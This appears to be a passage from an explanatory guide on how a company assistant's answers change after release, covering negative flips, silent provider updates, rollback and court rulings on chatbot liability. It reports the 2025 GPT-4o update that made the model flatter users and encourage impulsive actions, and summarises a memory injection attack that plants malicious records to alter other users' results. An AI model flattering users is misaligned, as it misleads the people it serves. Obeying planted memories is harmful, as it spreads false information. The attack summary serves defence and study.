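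This is a lot of work for a single wrong fact, and the result is uncertain. Corrections outside the model usually take less work, and the insurer can reverse them. LightEdit's memory also suits a closed model, but it can adjust token probabilities only if the provider allows it. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the model repeatedly handles a type of passage badly, for example by ignoring the conditions in a policy table. If the insurer needs to change the weights often, it needs a model it can run itself.

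### Showing that a fact is gone

Sometimes the insurer wants to remove a fact from the model rather than replace it. Suppose it fine-tuned the model on old help desk emails, and one of them named an employee and her illness. She may have a legal right to have the information erased. Researchers call the removal of learned information unlearning.

The insurer can show that an added fact works by asking for it in a reasonable range of ways and getting the right answer, but to show that a fact is gone, it would have to rule out every prompt that could bring it back. If 300 test questions fail to reveal the illness, probably fewer than 1% of questions of that kind would reveal it. But a curious colleague may instead name the illness and ask who had it. ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing the model's answer about a person's illness would not change its answer to that question.

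A reply of "I don't know" is also hard to interpret. The model may have lost the information, or it may have learned to decline that question while its weights still contain the answer. A wrong answer is ambiguous in the same way, since Meng and colleagues found that edited models also guess plausible new facts. If the model names the right illness, it may have guessed a common one.

An edit can leave evidence of what someone wanted to hide. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of a ROME edit can reveal which layer it changed, and how the edited matrix can help identify the type of fact involved. Anyone who obtained the edited weights might therefore learn that the insurer had altered information about someone's health.

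The most convincing way to remove the information is to retrain the model without the email. Retraining a large model from scratch would be extremely expensive. If the insurer used LoRA, though, the original weights never changed, so it can delete the added weights, remove the email from the examples and repeat only the fine-tuning. It then has a record of what went into the new version and doesn't have to infer that the information is gone because the model no longer mentions the illness. The original model could still contain the information if it was public before the provider trained that model. The insurer must also delete the email from the document collection and the logs, or the assistant may find it again.

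## What happens to earlier tests and corrections when the system changes after release?

The insurer tested its assistant in January and then corrected the answer about parental leave. In June an employee asks about her leave and reads "12 weeks" again, although nobody at the insurer has changed the policy, the search or the standing instructions. The January results were accurate for the system as it was then, but the provider may have changed the model since.

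### Four kinds of change

| Change | Example at the insurer | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces or alters the model or the software that runs it | The model's name stays the same, but requests now go to a newer version | Routine |
| The deployer edits the documents, search or instructions | The personnel department uploads a new leave policy | Routine |
| The system stores memories from conversations | The assistant saves an employee's remark about leave and adds it to later prompts | Some chatbots remember a user's own remarks; memories shared among staff are less established |
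| Someone retrains the weights on feedback | The project team turns thumbs-down ratings into training examples | Providers do this between versions; continuous retraining is mostly research |

NVIDIA retrained two components of its assistant on employees' complaints, so a company can do such retraining as an occasional project. Goemans and colleagues treat models that keep learning during use as a future development. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 20 models adapted to fields such as law, finance and healthcare, and found that developers rarely turn their updating methods into a reusable procedure. Research on the subject is active, and Abe, Lozano and colleagues (2026) organised a workshop called *Continual Learning for Enterprise AI Agents* for that year's NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

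Whether a correction still works with a new model depends on where the insurer made it. A corrected document stays corrected, though the new model may follow documents less readily. Approved answers that the system returns directly are unaffected because they bypass the model. The new model may ignore an added instruction or apply it too broadly. If the insurer fine-tuned the old model, it has to repeat the work, because the added weights fit only that model. Jiang and colleagues describe how a company must then choose between keeping its adaptations on an ageing model and paying to rebuild them on a better one.

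A new embedding model affects corrections that rely on similarity scores. It changes all the scores, so a threshold of 0.95 for stored answers may now let through questions that it used to exclude.

### Two points better, thirty answers worse

Suppose the insurer tests the old model and its replacement on the same 1,000 questions, and accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. Comparing the answers question by question shows that the new model corrected 50 of the old model's errors but got 30 questions wrong that the old model had answered correctly. If the test is representative, that means 2,500 corrected answers and 1,500 new mistakes in 50,000 questions a year.

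The update's new mistakes may matter more than its repairs, because staff have learned to trust the answers that used to be right. The topics of the answers matter too. If all the repaired answers were about expenses forms and just one of the newly wrong answers was about medical cover, where an error does 99 times as much harm, the update would do more harm than good.

Researchers call a right answer that becomes wrong after an update a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of negative flips by the number of all questions, which gives 3% here. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide it by the number of answers that were right before:

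negative flip rate = (right before and wrong after) / (right before) = 30/900 ≈ 3.3%

The second formula suits the insurer better, since it gives the chance that an answer it could previously rely on is now wrong.

Sheng and Lu measured this rate for five updates of openly published models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The table gives the results for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, with the range for all five updates in the last column.

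| Questions | Change in accuracy | Right answers that became wrong | Negative flip rate | Range for five updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 | 2.6% | 2.6–23.6% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | +7.5 points | 180 of 3,437 | 5.2% | 5.2–55.2% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | +1.2 points | 15 of 125 | 12.0% | 10.4–25.4% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 | 29.3% | 24.7–29.3% |

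Across these and two other question sets, accuracy rose in 29 of 30 comparisons, but all 30 included negative flips. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

The high rates on exam questions partly reflect luck. Qwen2.5 got only about four in ten of them right, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses that Qwen3 might not repeat. Qwen2.5 got about nine in ten of the school mathematics questions right, and Qwen3 got few of those wrong. Reading a number from a handbook may be closer to the school mathematics, but the insurer would have to measure its own rate.

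Random variation can also look like a negative flip. If both versions answer a question correctly nine times in ten, a single comparison will show a negative flip 9% of the time even though nothing has changed. Sheng and Lu switched off random token choice to avoid this, but they cite Cacioli (2026), who argues for repeated sampling instead. The insurer could run the old model twice and count the apparent flips to see how many to expect without an update.

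*Improving Prediction Backward-Compatiblility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion* (2023) attributes negative flips to chance in training and to any differences in design or training data between the old and new models. A small update isn't necessarily safer, since *MUSCLE* (2024) reports more negative flips when the gain in accuracy is smaller. The insurer also can't retest only the questions on which the old model had low confidence, because Sheng and Lu found that low confidence predicted flips fairly well on multiple-choice questions but much less well in mathematics and programming.

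Improving a system's search can also break some answers. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25, a formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, with each of three trained models. On 3,452 questions answerable from Wikipedia, one model raised the number with a relevant passage in the top ten from 1,600 to 2,959, but it failed on 63 (3.9%) of the 1,600 questions where BM25 had succeeded. On financial questions, the three models failed on 9–12% of the questions where BM25 had succeeded.

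Losses were higher when an answer needed several passages. On HotpotQA, they were about 2% when finding any one relevant passage counted as success, but 12–17% when the search had to find all of them. If an employee's entitlement depends on both the leave policy and her contract, for example, the search would have to find both.

Irankhah and Arif reduced the losses by combining the old and new rankings. Each passage gets a score from its position in both:

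score = 1/(60 + rank in old search) + 1/(60 + rank in new search)

With one of the models, this cut the number of lost questions from 97 to 23, but it also reduced the net gain over BM25 from 1,177 questions to 873. When a language model received the results, only some of the lost passages led to wrong answers.

### What providers disclose

The best-known early study of such changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and reported that its accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. When they added numbers that weren't prime, they found that the March version usually answered "prime" and the June version usually answered "not prime",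 so the apparent drop in accuracy was mostly a change in the default guess. A revised version of the study included both primes and non-primes and reported a fall from 84% to 51%.

The critics also noted that the study had counted working code as a failure when the model put formatting marks around it. They accepted that the model's behaviour had changed but denied that this showed a loss of ability. A change in behaviour can still cause trouble for a deployer, because software that expects plain code may stop working when the marks appear.

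A customer can prepare for such changes only if the provider announces them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined disclosures by nine providers and seven hosts, which are companies that run other companies' models for customers. An update counts as silent if it materially affects what users see and the provider doesn't publicly link it to a named version and a date. One rater scored the providers on 29 questions, using documentation, terms of service, archived web pages and ordinary access to the models. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores.

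| What an outsider can find | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Release notes or a list of changes | 8 |
| Documentation for fixing the exact version | 5 |
| Descriptions of changes in a model's behaviour | 3 or 4 (the paper gives both) |
| A list of the version behind each general name | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1, partly |
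| A way to verify that the model in use is the one evaluated | 0 |

The average score was 44% of the maximum. OpenAI scored highest and Meta lowest. One of the clearest examples of a system changing after release is DeepSeek's model name "deepseek-chat", which pointed to ten successive releases over 19 months. DeepSeek documented these releases, so a careful customer could have followed them, but the customer's software would have kept using the same name.

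Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure, so their scores don't show how often providers change models silently or whether the changes do harm. Some of their criteria are strict. To pass the last test in the table, a provider would need a public way to prove which weights, instructions and filters were in use. Independent checks may also breach a provider's terms, because six of the nine providers have terms that forbid benchmarking or could be read that way.

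### Knowing the model without knowing what changed

Update opacity occurs when a system changes and the people who rely on it cannot tell why it now gives a different answer to the same question. Hatherley first defined the term for experts comparing two versions of a model. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) extends it to other users and to changes around the model, such as new data processing or a redesigned interface.

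Update opacity makes it hard to explain why an answer changed, such as from 16 in May to 12 in June, whereas the opacity of a fixed model makes it hard to explain a single answer, such as why the assistant gives 12. Even if the insurer established that the new model takes the 12 from a sentence about agency staff, it wouldn't know whether the old model had processed that sentence differently or had never received it.

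Even a readable system can have update opacity. If a supplier replaced half of MYCIN's rules without listing the changes, a physician could read every current rule and still not know why today's diagnosis differs from yesterday's. But a record showing that the search now sends the model six passages instead of eight could explain a new mistake, even if nobody understands the model's weights.

Ferrario and Hatherley describe three ways update opacity arises. The change may have gone unrecorded. It may be recorded somewhere the user can't find, such as the IT department's files. Or the user may have the record but be unable to use it, because it is too technical or there is no time to read it.

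Ferrario and Hatherley propose setting thresholds in advance, because announcing every change would make the important ones easy to miss. In their simplified example, a system is at the highest level as long as its accuracy is above 90%. Falling below that triggers a review, while changes within a level are reported to the people whose use of the system they affect. This distinction would help the insurer, because an update that raises accuracy from 90% to 92% can still make the answer about leave wrong. But the proposal is conceptual. It leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to each organisation, and the insurer would have to find out whether its staff read and understand the notices.

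### Two failures that the providers' tests missed

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked useful separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

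The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and released the update. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. On Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

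OpenAI's account concerns the model's manner and doesn't measure factual errors. But a more agreeable model could more often confirm an employee's wrong guess about her leave, and a test with only neutral questions would miss this.

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three faults in the software and servers that run its models made Claude's answers worse between August and early September.

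From 5 August, one fault sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed requests made the fault worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too, while other users noticed nothing. The fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests from customers who bought the service through Amazon, and less than 0.0004% from those who bought it through Google.

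Another fault sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. Engineers exposed the last fault when they removed an old workaround. They had added it in December 2024 because the software occasionally dropped the most probable token, and in August they believed they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the method for finding the most probable tokens. Sculley and colleagues warned about this kind of hidden dependence between fixes.

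Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and small trial releases missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Each company wrote its own account, so outsiders can't confirm every detail, but neither account is flattering. Anthropic's account also shows that a customer can keep the same model version and still get worse answers.

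### How one user's mistake reaches everyone

Memory lets a system reuse what it has learned from conversations without changing its weights. If the insurer's assistant keeps a separate memory for each employee, one who insists that leave is 12 weeks can mislead only himself. If all staff share one memory, the assistant may save "Parental leave is 12 weeks" as a fact, then retrieve and repeat it when someone else asks about leave. If it also saves its own answers, it will soon have several records that agree but all come from the same remark. Removing the old policy file would leave these records in place, and *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* found that an obsolete memory can override a correction.

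Someone can also plant a false record on purpose. Dong, Xu and colleagues tested this in *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (2025), using agents that saved past exchanges and reused them as examples for later users. The attacker could only ask questions and read the replies. The attacks stored a malicious record more than 95% of the time and, in most tests, changed the result of another user's later request more than 70% of the time. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that the attack is much less effective when the memory already contains genuine records. An assistant with a new, nearly empty memory may therefore be at greater risk than one that has been in use for a year.

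Retraining on feedback can spread errors through the model's weights. Long-serving staff who remember the old policy may give the correct answer, "16 weeks", a thumbs-down and the outdated answer, "12 weeks", a thumbs-up. A model trained on those ratings would learn the wrong number, and nobody could fix it by deleting a single record.

Updating a model with new data can introduce errors even when the data is correct. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, found that simply retraining a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, on updated data caused negative flips, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right. Setting the weights between their old and new values reduced the number of flips and kept the gain in accuracy. They tested classification tasks, so the result may not carry over to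 a model that writes answers.

### Fixing the version

The insurer can avoid some surprises by requesting a dated version of the model instead of a general name that may later refer to a newer one. This gives it time to test the replacement, but only until the provider retires the old version. Retirement dates depend on the host. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. The insurer therefore needs the date from the company that runs its model and should schedule the tests well before then.

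A dated version doesn't specify everything that can affect a model's answers. Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. Hosts may also store the weights with less numerical precision to save memory, which can change the answers. Only one of the seven hosts stated the precision for each model. Replicate, another host, identifies each deployed model by a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can check that it is still identical to the one tested. The insurer could get similar assurance by running an openly published model itself.

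### Repeating the tests

A regression test is a fixed set of questions that the insurer repeats after every change, including its own changes to documents and instructions. It should include every question whose answer the insurer has corrected, along with the reworded and neighbouring questions used to check each correction. The insurer has to save the individual answers as well as the total score, or it won't see the 30 broken answers when that score improves.

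The marking has to stay the same too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a passage is relevant to a question. Replacing a model with a newer version, with nothing else changed, made some judgements worse in all six model families. If the insurer uses a language model to mark answers, a new version of that model could therefore make an unchanged assistant seem better or worse.

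Because some changes come without notice, the insurer should also run part of the test on a schedule. After its faults, Anthropic promised to test quality continuously on the systems that serve customers. But a regression test can only find the kinds of failure it was written to check for, and OpenAI's tests had not checked for flattery.

### Releasing a change in stages

In a staged release, a small group uses the new version before everyone else does. At the insurer, 5% of staff would ask about 48 questions a week. If the update broke 3% of answers, the group would receive one or two new mistakes a week. If one employee in five notices a mistake and one in ten of those who notice reports it, as before, the department would wait about eight months for the first report.

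A short trial without complaints is therefore weak evidence that the new version is safe. The insurer learns more if an expert marks the answers, or if both versions answer the same real questions and someone reviews the differences. During the comparison, staff see only the old version's answers, so it can't harm them, but the insurer pays for two answers to each question.

### Tracing each memory to its source

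The system can record who supplied each memory, when and in which conversation they supplied it, which document supports it, and whom it applies to. If "Parental leave is 12 weeks" turns out to be wrong, the personnel department can then find it and delete everything the system derived from it. The insurer could also keep memories private until the owner of the policy approves them for all staff.

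Such a record shows where a claim came from but not whether it is true. It is also easy to lose. A system that condenses ten conversations into one summary has to attach all ten sources to it, or nobody will know which part came from the mistaken colleague.

### Going back to the old version

Rollback means restoring an earlier version after a bad change. To do this, the insurer has to record which model, documents, search settings, instructions and stored answers were in use together. Jiang and colleagues recommend that organisations prepare for rollback before each release and record what changed, why, who approved it and how it affected the system's behaviour. The insurer must also be able to restore each part separately, because restoring everything from last December to get the old model back would also bring back the old leave policy.

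Rolling back an update can break more answers than the update did. In the insurer's example, restoring the old model would fix the 30 answers the update broke but lose the 50 it repaired. That is a negative flip rate of 50/920, or 5.4%, compared with 3.3% for the update. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* reports the same pattern after successful upgrades. Rollback may still be right if the 30 answers concern medical cover, but the insurer should run its regression test on the rollback as well as the update.

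Sheng and Lu tried a compromise in which the old model answers only the 10% of questions where a negative flip seems most likely. In three tests of signals that compare the two models, this changed overall accuracy by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points. It usually repaired some flips but lost some answers that only the new model got right. These signals require access to both models' internal numbers, which providers of closed models don't share, and the old model has to remain available.

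Rolling back the system doesn't withdraw answers that people have already received. If, from 3 to 20 June, the assistant wrongly told staff that leave was 12 weeks, the insurer can use its log to find out who asked about leave in that period and send them the correct number. Without a log of versions and answers, the insurer has to wait for them to complain.

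## Who is responsible for a wrong answer from a system that has changed since it was approved?

In June an employee of the insurer reads in the assistant's answer that she can take 12 weeks of leave, so she books a nursery place and returns to work four weeks early. In October she discovers that she could have taken 16 weeks and asks the company to refund the €1,200 she paid the nursery. The personnel department approved the assistant in January, but since then the provider has replaced the model and the IT department has adjusted the search. Nobody who approved the system saw the answer she received, and the personnel department, the provider and the IT department can each plausibly blame someone else.

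### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this kind of difficulty in *The responsibility gap* (2004), long before companies used language models. He was writing about machines that learn during use, and his argument runs as follows:

1. We can justly hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
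2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manufacturer determines how it behaves and the operator follows the manual, so we blame the manufacturer for a defect and the operator for misuse.
3. A learning machine can change its own rules of behaviour during use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible.
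5. Society won't give up such machines, so it faces a gap that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility can't close.

The third step only partly fits the insurer's assistant. Nobody could have predicted its exact answer, but its weights don't change during use. It behaved differently in June because people had replaced one part and adjusted another. A system that saves memories from conversations or retrains itself on ratings would fit the argument better.

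The first step is doubtful too, because we often hold people responsible for things they can't predict in detail. The owner of a dog doesn't know which visitor it will bite, but can keep it on a lead. The insurer can't predict each answer either, but it decides which topics the assistant covers, who reviews its answers and whether to test an update before staff use it.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) denies that the gap exists. He argues that holding someone responsible can mean asking for their reasons, judging their character or penalizing them, and that these practices are flexible enough to cope with new technology. The employee can ask the personnel department why it let the assistant answer questions about leave, even if nobody there can explain how the model arrived at "12".

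Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) agree that the problem is real but think Matthias described only part of it. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, they distinguish four difficulties: finding someone to blame, getting people to explain their conduct, holding public bodies to account, and making people feel obliged to prevent harm. They trace these to organisations and laws as well as to machine learning. Part of their remedy is to require that at least one person involved in designing or using a system understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it.

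The insurer could fail this requirement even if its model never learned. The personnel officer who approved the system knows the leave policy but not how the search works, and the engineer who changed the search doesn't know the policy. Giving one of them the authority to stop an update, and the information to judge it, would do more to establish responsibility for a wrong answer than making the model more predictable.

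Even if the insurer tested the assistant properly, corrected known errors and reviewed each update, a wrong answer might still reach an employee without anyone having behaved badly. Someone may still owe the employee an apology, a correction or money.

Organisations may also be too quick to assign blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined accidents including the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Blame tended to fall on the operators, although the design of the automated systems had limited what they could see and do. Elish compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs blame that might otherwise fall on the technology.

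At the insurer, the person nearest to the wrong answer might be a help desk worker who forwarded it or the specialist who approves hundreds of clauses a day. It might even be the employee herself, if the company replies that she should have opened the link.

### The chatbot on Air Canada's website

Courts can decide who must pay damages or stop a practice without deciding who is morally to blame. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

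Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused a refund. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

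Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

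Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, negligently made an inaccurate or misleading statement, and caused a loss to someone who reasonably relied on it. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another, or know which part to believe. The airline also tried to rely on the terms of its tariff but never produced them.

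The flights would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced fare. Rivers awarded the difference of C$650.88, plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, for a total of C$812.02.

Air Canada gave the tribunal in *Moffatt* no information about what kind of chatbot it used, though people often cite the case as one about generative AI. The conversation took place earlier in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the reply may well have been prewritten text. The tribunal's reasoning applies either way. Mondaq notes that the tribunal needed little AI-specific law, but warns against giving a small claims decision too much authority, since it doesn't bind American courts. The decision mentions no evidence about how the airline had tested the chatbot, so it leaves open whether good test records would help a more careful company.

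### A correction that proved control

A German case concerns a system that is probably much closer to the insurer's. Two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick manage Aesthetify, a company that offers beauty treatments. On 3 April 2025 a user received a message from the chatbot on the company's website saying that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither has that qualification. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued the company. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm gave its judgment on 12 May 2026, and the association has published it.

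According to the company, a contractor had built the chatbot and loaded only the company's web pages and common questions into its database. None of these described the two managers as specialists. The website had at some point advertised specialist qualifications held by other doctors on the staff, so the model may have wrongly given the two managers the same title. The court didn't need to decide whether this was the cause.

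The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, and that nobody could determine whether the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination had caused the answer. The company concluded that the answer was therefore not its own act. The court rejected this argument, which is close to Matthias's. It considered the chatbot a technical tool that the company used to communicate with customers, and found that the company had enough control over it.

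The court took the company's fix as proof of that control. After a warning letter, the company had a line added to the prompt calling for neutral answers to questions about specialists, and a filter added to suppress the German word for "specialist", and the false statements stopped. The court accepted that no person had decided on the individual answer and that outsiders couldn't follow how the chatbot produced it, but this made no difference because people had chosen to use the chatbot and decided how to set it up. HÄRTING's *A chatbot gone astray* adds that the court refused to treat the AI as a third party whose wrongdoing the company had merely made possible.

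The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and to pay €260 for the warning letter. Aesthetify could have added the filter at any time, whether or not it chose to, and leaving the error in place would have misled more customers. These are reasons for a company to correct its assistant even if it worries that correcting it could create evidence against the company. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

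### Google's summaries in Munich and Berlin

Two other German courts ruled within days of each other on AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates above its search results. In January 2026, users who searched for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam" got a summary that began with "Yes" and connected two publishers with subscription traps and dubious companies. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word for "scam".

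On 28 May 2026, in case 26 O 869/26, LG München I (2026), the regional court in Munich, held Google directly responsible for these claims. German law had previously protected search engines, which had to act only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. The court gave three grounds for not extending that protection to the summaries:

- **Google's own words:** the system didn't just list pages. It answered the question, arranged the material under its own headings and added advice. Google had introduced the system and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.
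- **Claims found in no source:** none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies. The court gave this ground the most weight. As PPC Land points out, the source that both summaries listed first was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publishers.
- **A gap in protection:** the publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the claims. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, the publishers might have no remedy at all.

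Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that someone who makes a false statement is not excused just because readers could disprove it. The summary was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The feature would also lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

Research on users supports the court's view. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, few participants opened a source, and checking one doesn't always help. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi in which 91% of the summaries were correct, but the linked sources didn't back up 56% of the correct ones.

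Google also said that its system had since changed and no longer showed the disputed text. The court did not count this as a correction. It still saw a risk of repetition, because Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty and couldn't rule out that its algorithms would produce the claims again. This may be the most useful part of the judgment for anyone dealing with a recurring error, since an answer that disappears after one update may come back after the next.

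The ruling is a preliminary injunction, so the court decided quickly and on a lower standard of proof than in a full trial. It didn't have to find fault, and it awarded no damages. In June Google said it planned to appeal, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*.

On 1 June a regional court in Berlin took a different view, treating Google's AI summaries as a "new search result format" for content from other websites, according to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*. SKW Schwarz explains that the summaries had named a company's perfumes alongside cheaper "scent twins" and linked to the sellers. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* notes that the court rejected both the trade mark and unfair competition claims.

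The Berlin and Munich rulings conflict over what an AI summary is, but both results could be right. The Berlin summaries largely matched the ordinary search results below them, so the main reason for the Munich ruling did not apply. In the terms used for citations, the Berlin summaries were mostly grounded and the Munich ones were not.

### From public search to a company's assistant

Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, argues that the Munich principle applies to any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public. In one respect the insurer's position is weaker than Google's, because its assistant answers in the insurer's name about the insurer's own policies, so the insurer can hardly claim to be pointing users to other people's content. *Moffatt* and the Hamm judgment are therefore more relevant to a customer assistant than either case on search.

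In another respect, the Munich case is less like the employee's, because it protected publishers from false claims about them, whereas she relied on a false statement about her own leave. All four cases also concerned answers on public websites. An employee would probably base her claim on her employment contract or her employer's duty of care, and the result would depend on national law.

If the policy gives her 16 weeks, a wrong answer from the assistant doesn't reduce her entitlement to 12. It is harder to decide whether the insurer must pay for the nursery place she booked because she believed the answer. If the assistant had said "20 weeks" instead, the insurer could reply that software has no authority to change the policy. According to Mondaq, this argument may defeat a claim to the extra leave without defeating a claim for losses caused by relying on the answer.

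How the insurer set up the assistant would also matter. Mondaq contrasts a public chatbot that gives office hours with one inside a customer's account that addresses her by name and states her payment deadline. It is more reasonable to rely on the second. A general warning that answers may contain errors would be one factor among others, and it would carry less weight if the insurer invited staff to ask the assistant about leave and made the personnel department hard to reach.

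A company can also get into trouble when every answer is correct. Suppose a customer tells a bank's chatbot "That transfer was not mine" and gets a polite reply, but nobody passes the message on. Under an American rule on electronic transfers, a customer's notice of an error can start a formal investigation with deadlines. According to Mondaq, whether a chat message counts as notice depends on the rule, the message and the bank's procedures, so the bank should decide where such messages go before it launches the chatbot.

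DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability (liability without fault) for what companies' chatbots state on their own websites. That goes somewhat beyond the court decisions, since *Moffatt* still rested on a lack of reasonable care. In California, AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else shares the fault.

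### Liability for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, will also let people who suffer certain kinds of harm claim against the maker of the software. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must implement it in national law by the same date, and claimants will sue under those national laws, so the insurer needs to check the national text as well.

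A manufacturer is liable under the directive for damage caused by a defective product, even without negligence. Article 4 counts software as a product, and according to the recitals this includes AI systems and software that customers use over a network. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a product probably had no defect when they put it on the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect lies in software, an update or a missing safety update that was within the manufacturer's control. A provider that replaces a hosted model in June therefore can't defend itself by showing that the system was safe in January. Article 7 also requires judges to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release when they assess whether a product is defective.

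The insurer could become liable as a manufacturer. Article 8 extends liability to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and makes it available to others. Fine-tuning an open model and offering the result to customers might qualify if the change was large enough to affect safety.

Opacity could help the claimant. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and under Article 10 the court must presume a defect if the company does not disclose it. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

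But the directive doesn't cover most losses from a wrong answer about a policy. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim. Purely financial losses don't qualify, which rules out the nursery bill and would have ruled out Moffatt's air fare.

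The customer with the heart condition might have a claim if the assistant wrongly told her she had no cover and she became seriously ill after putting off treatment. The provider could still point to the recitals, which say that information is not a product. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held under the previous directive that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. Courts still have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is more like the advice in a newspaper or the behaviour of software.

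### When a change requires a new assessment

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies before anyone suffers harm. The strictest apply to high-risk systems, a category that depends mainly on a system's intended purpose and much less on its technology.

| What people use the assistant for | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Telling staff about leave, expenses or procedures | Normally not |
| Telling customers what a product or policy covers | Normally not |
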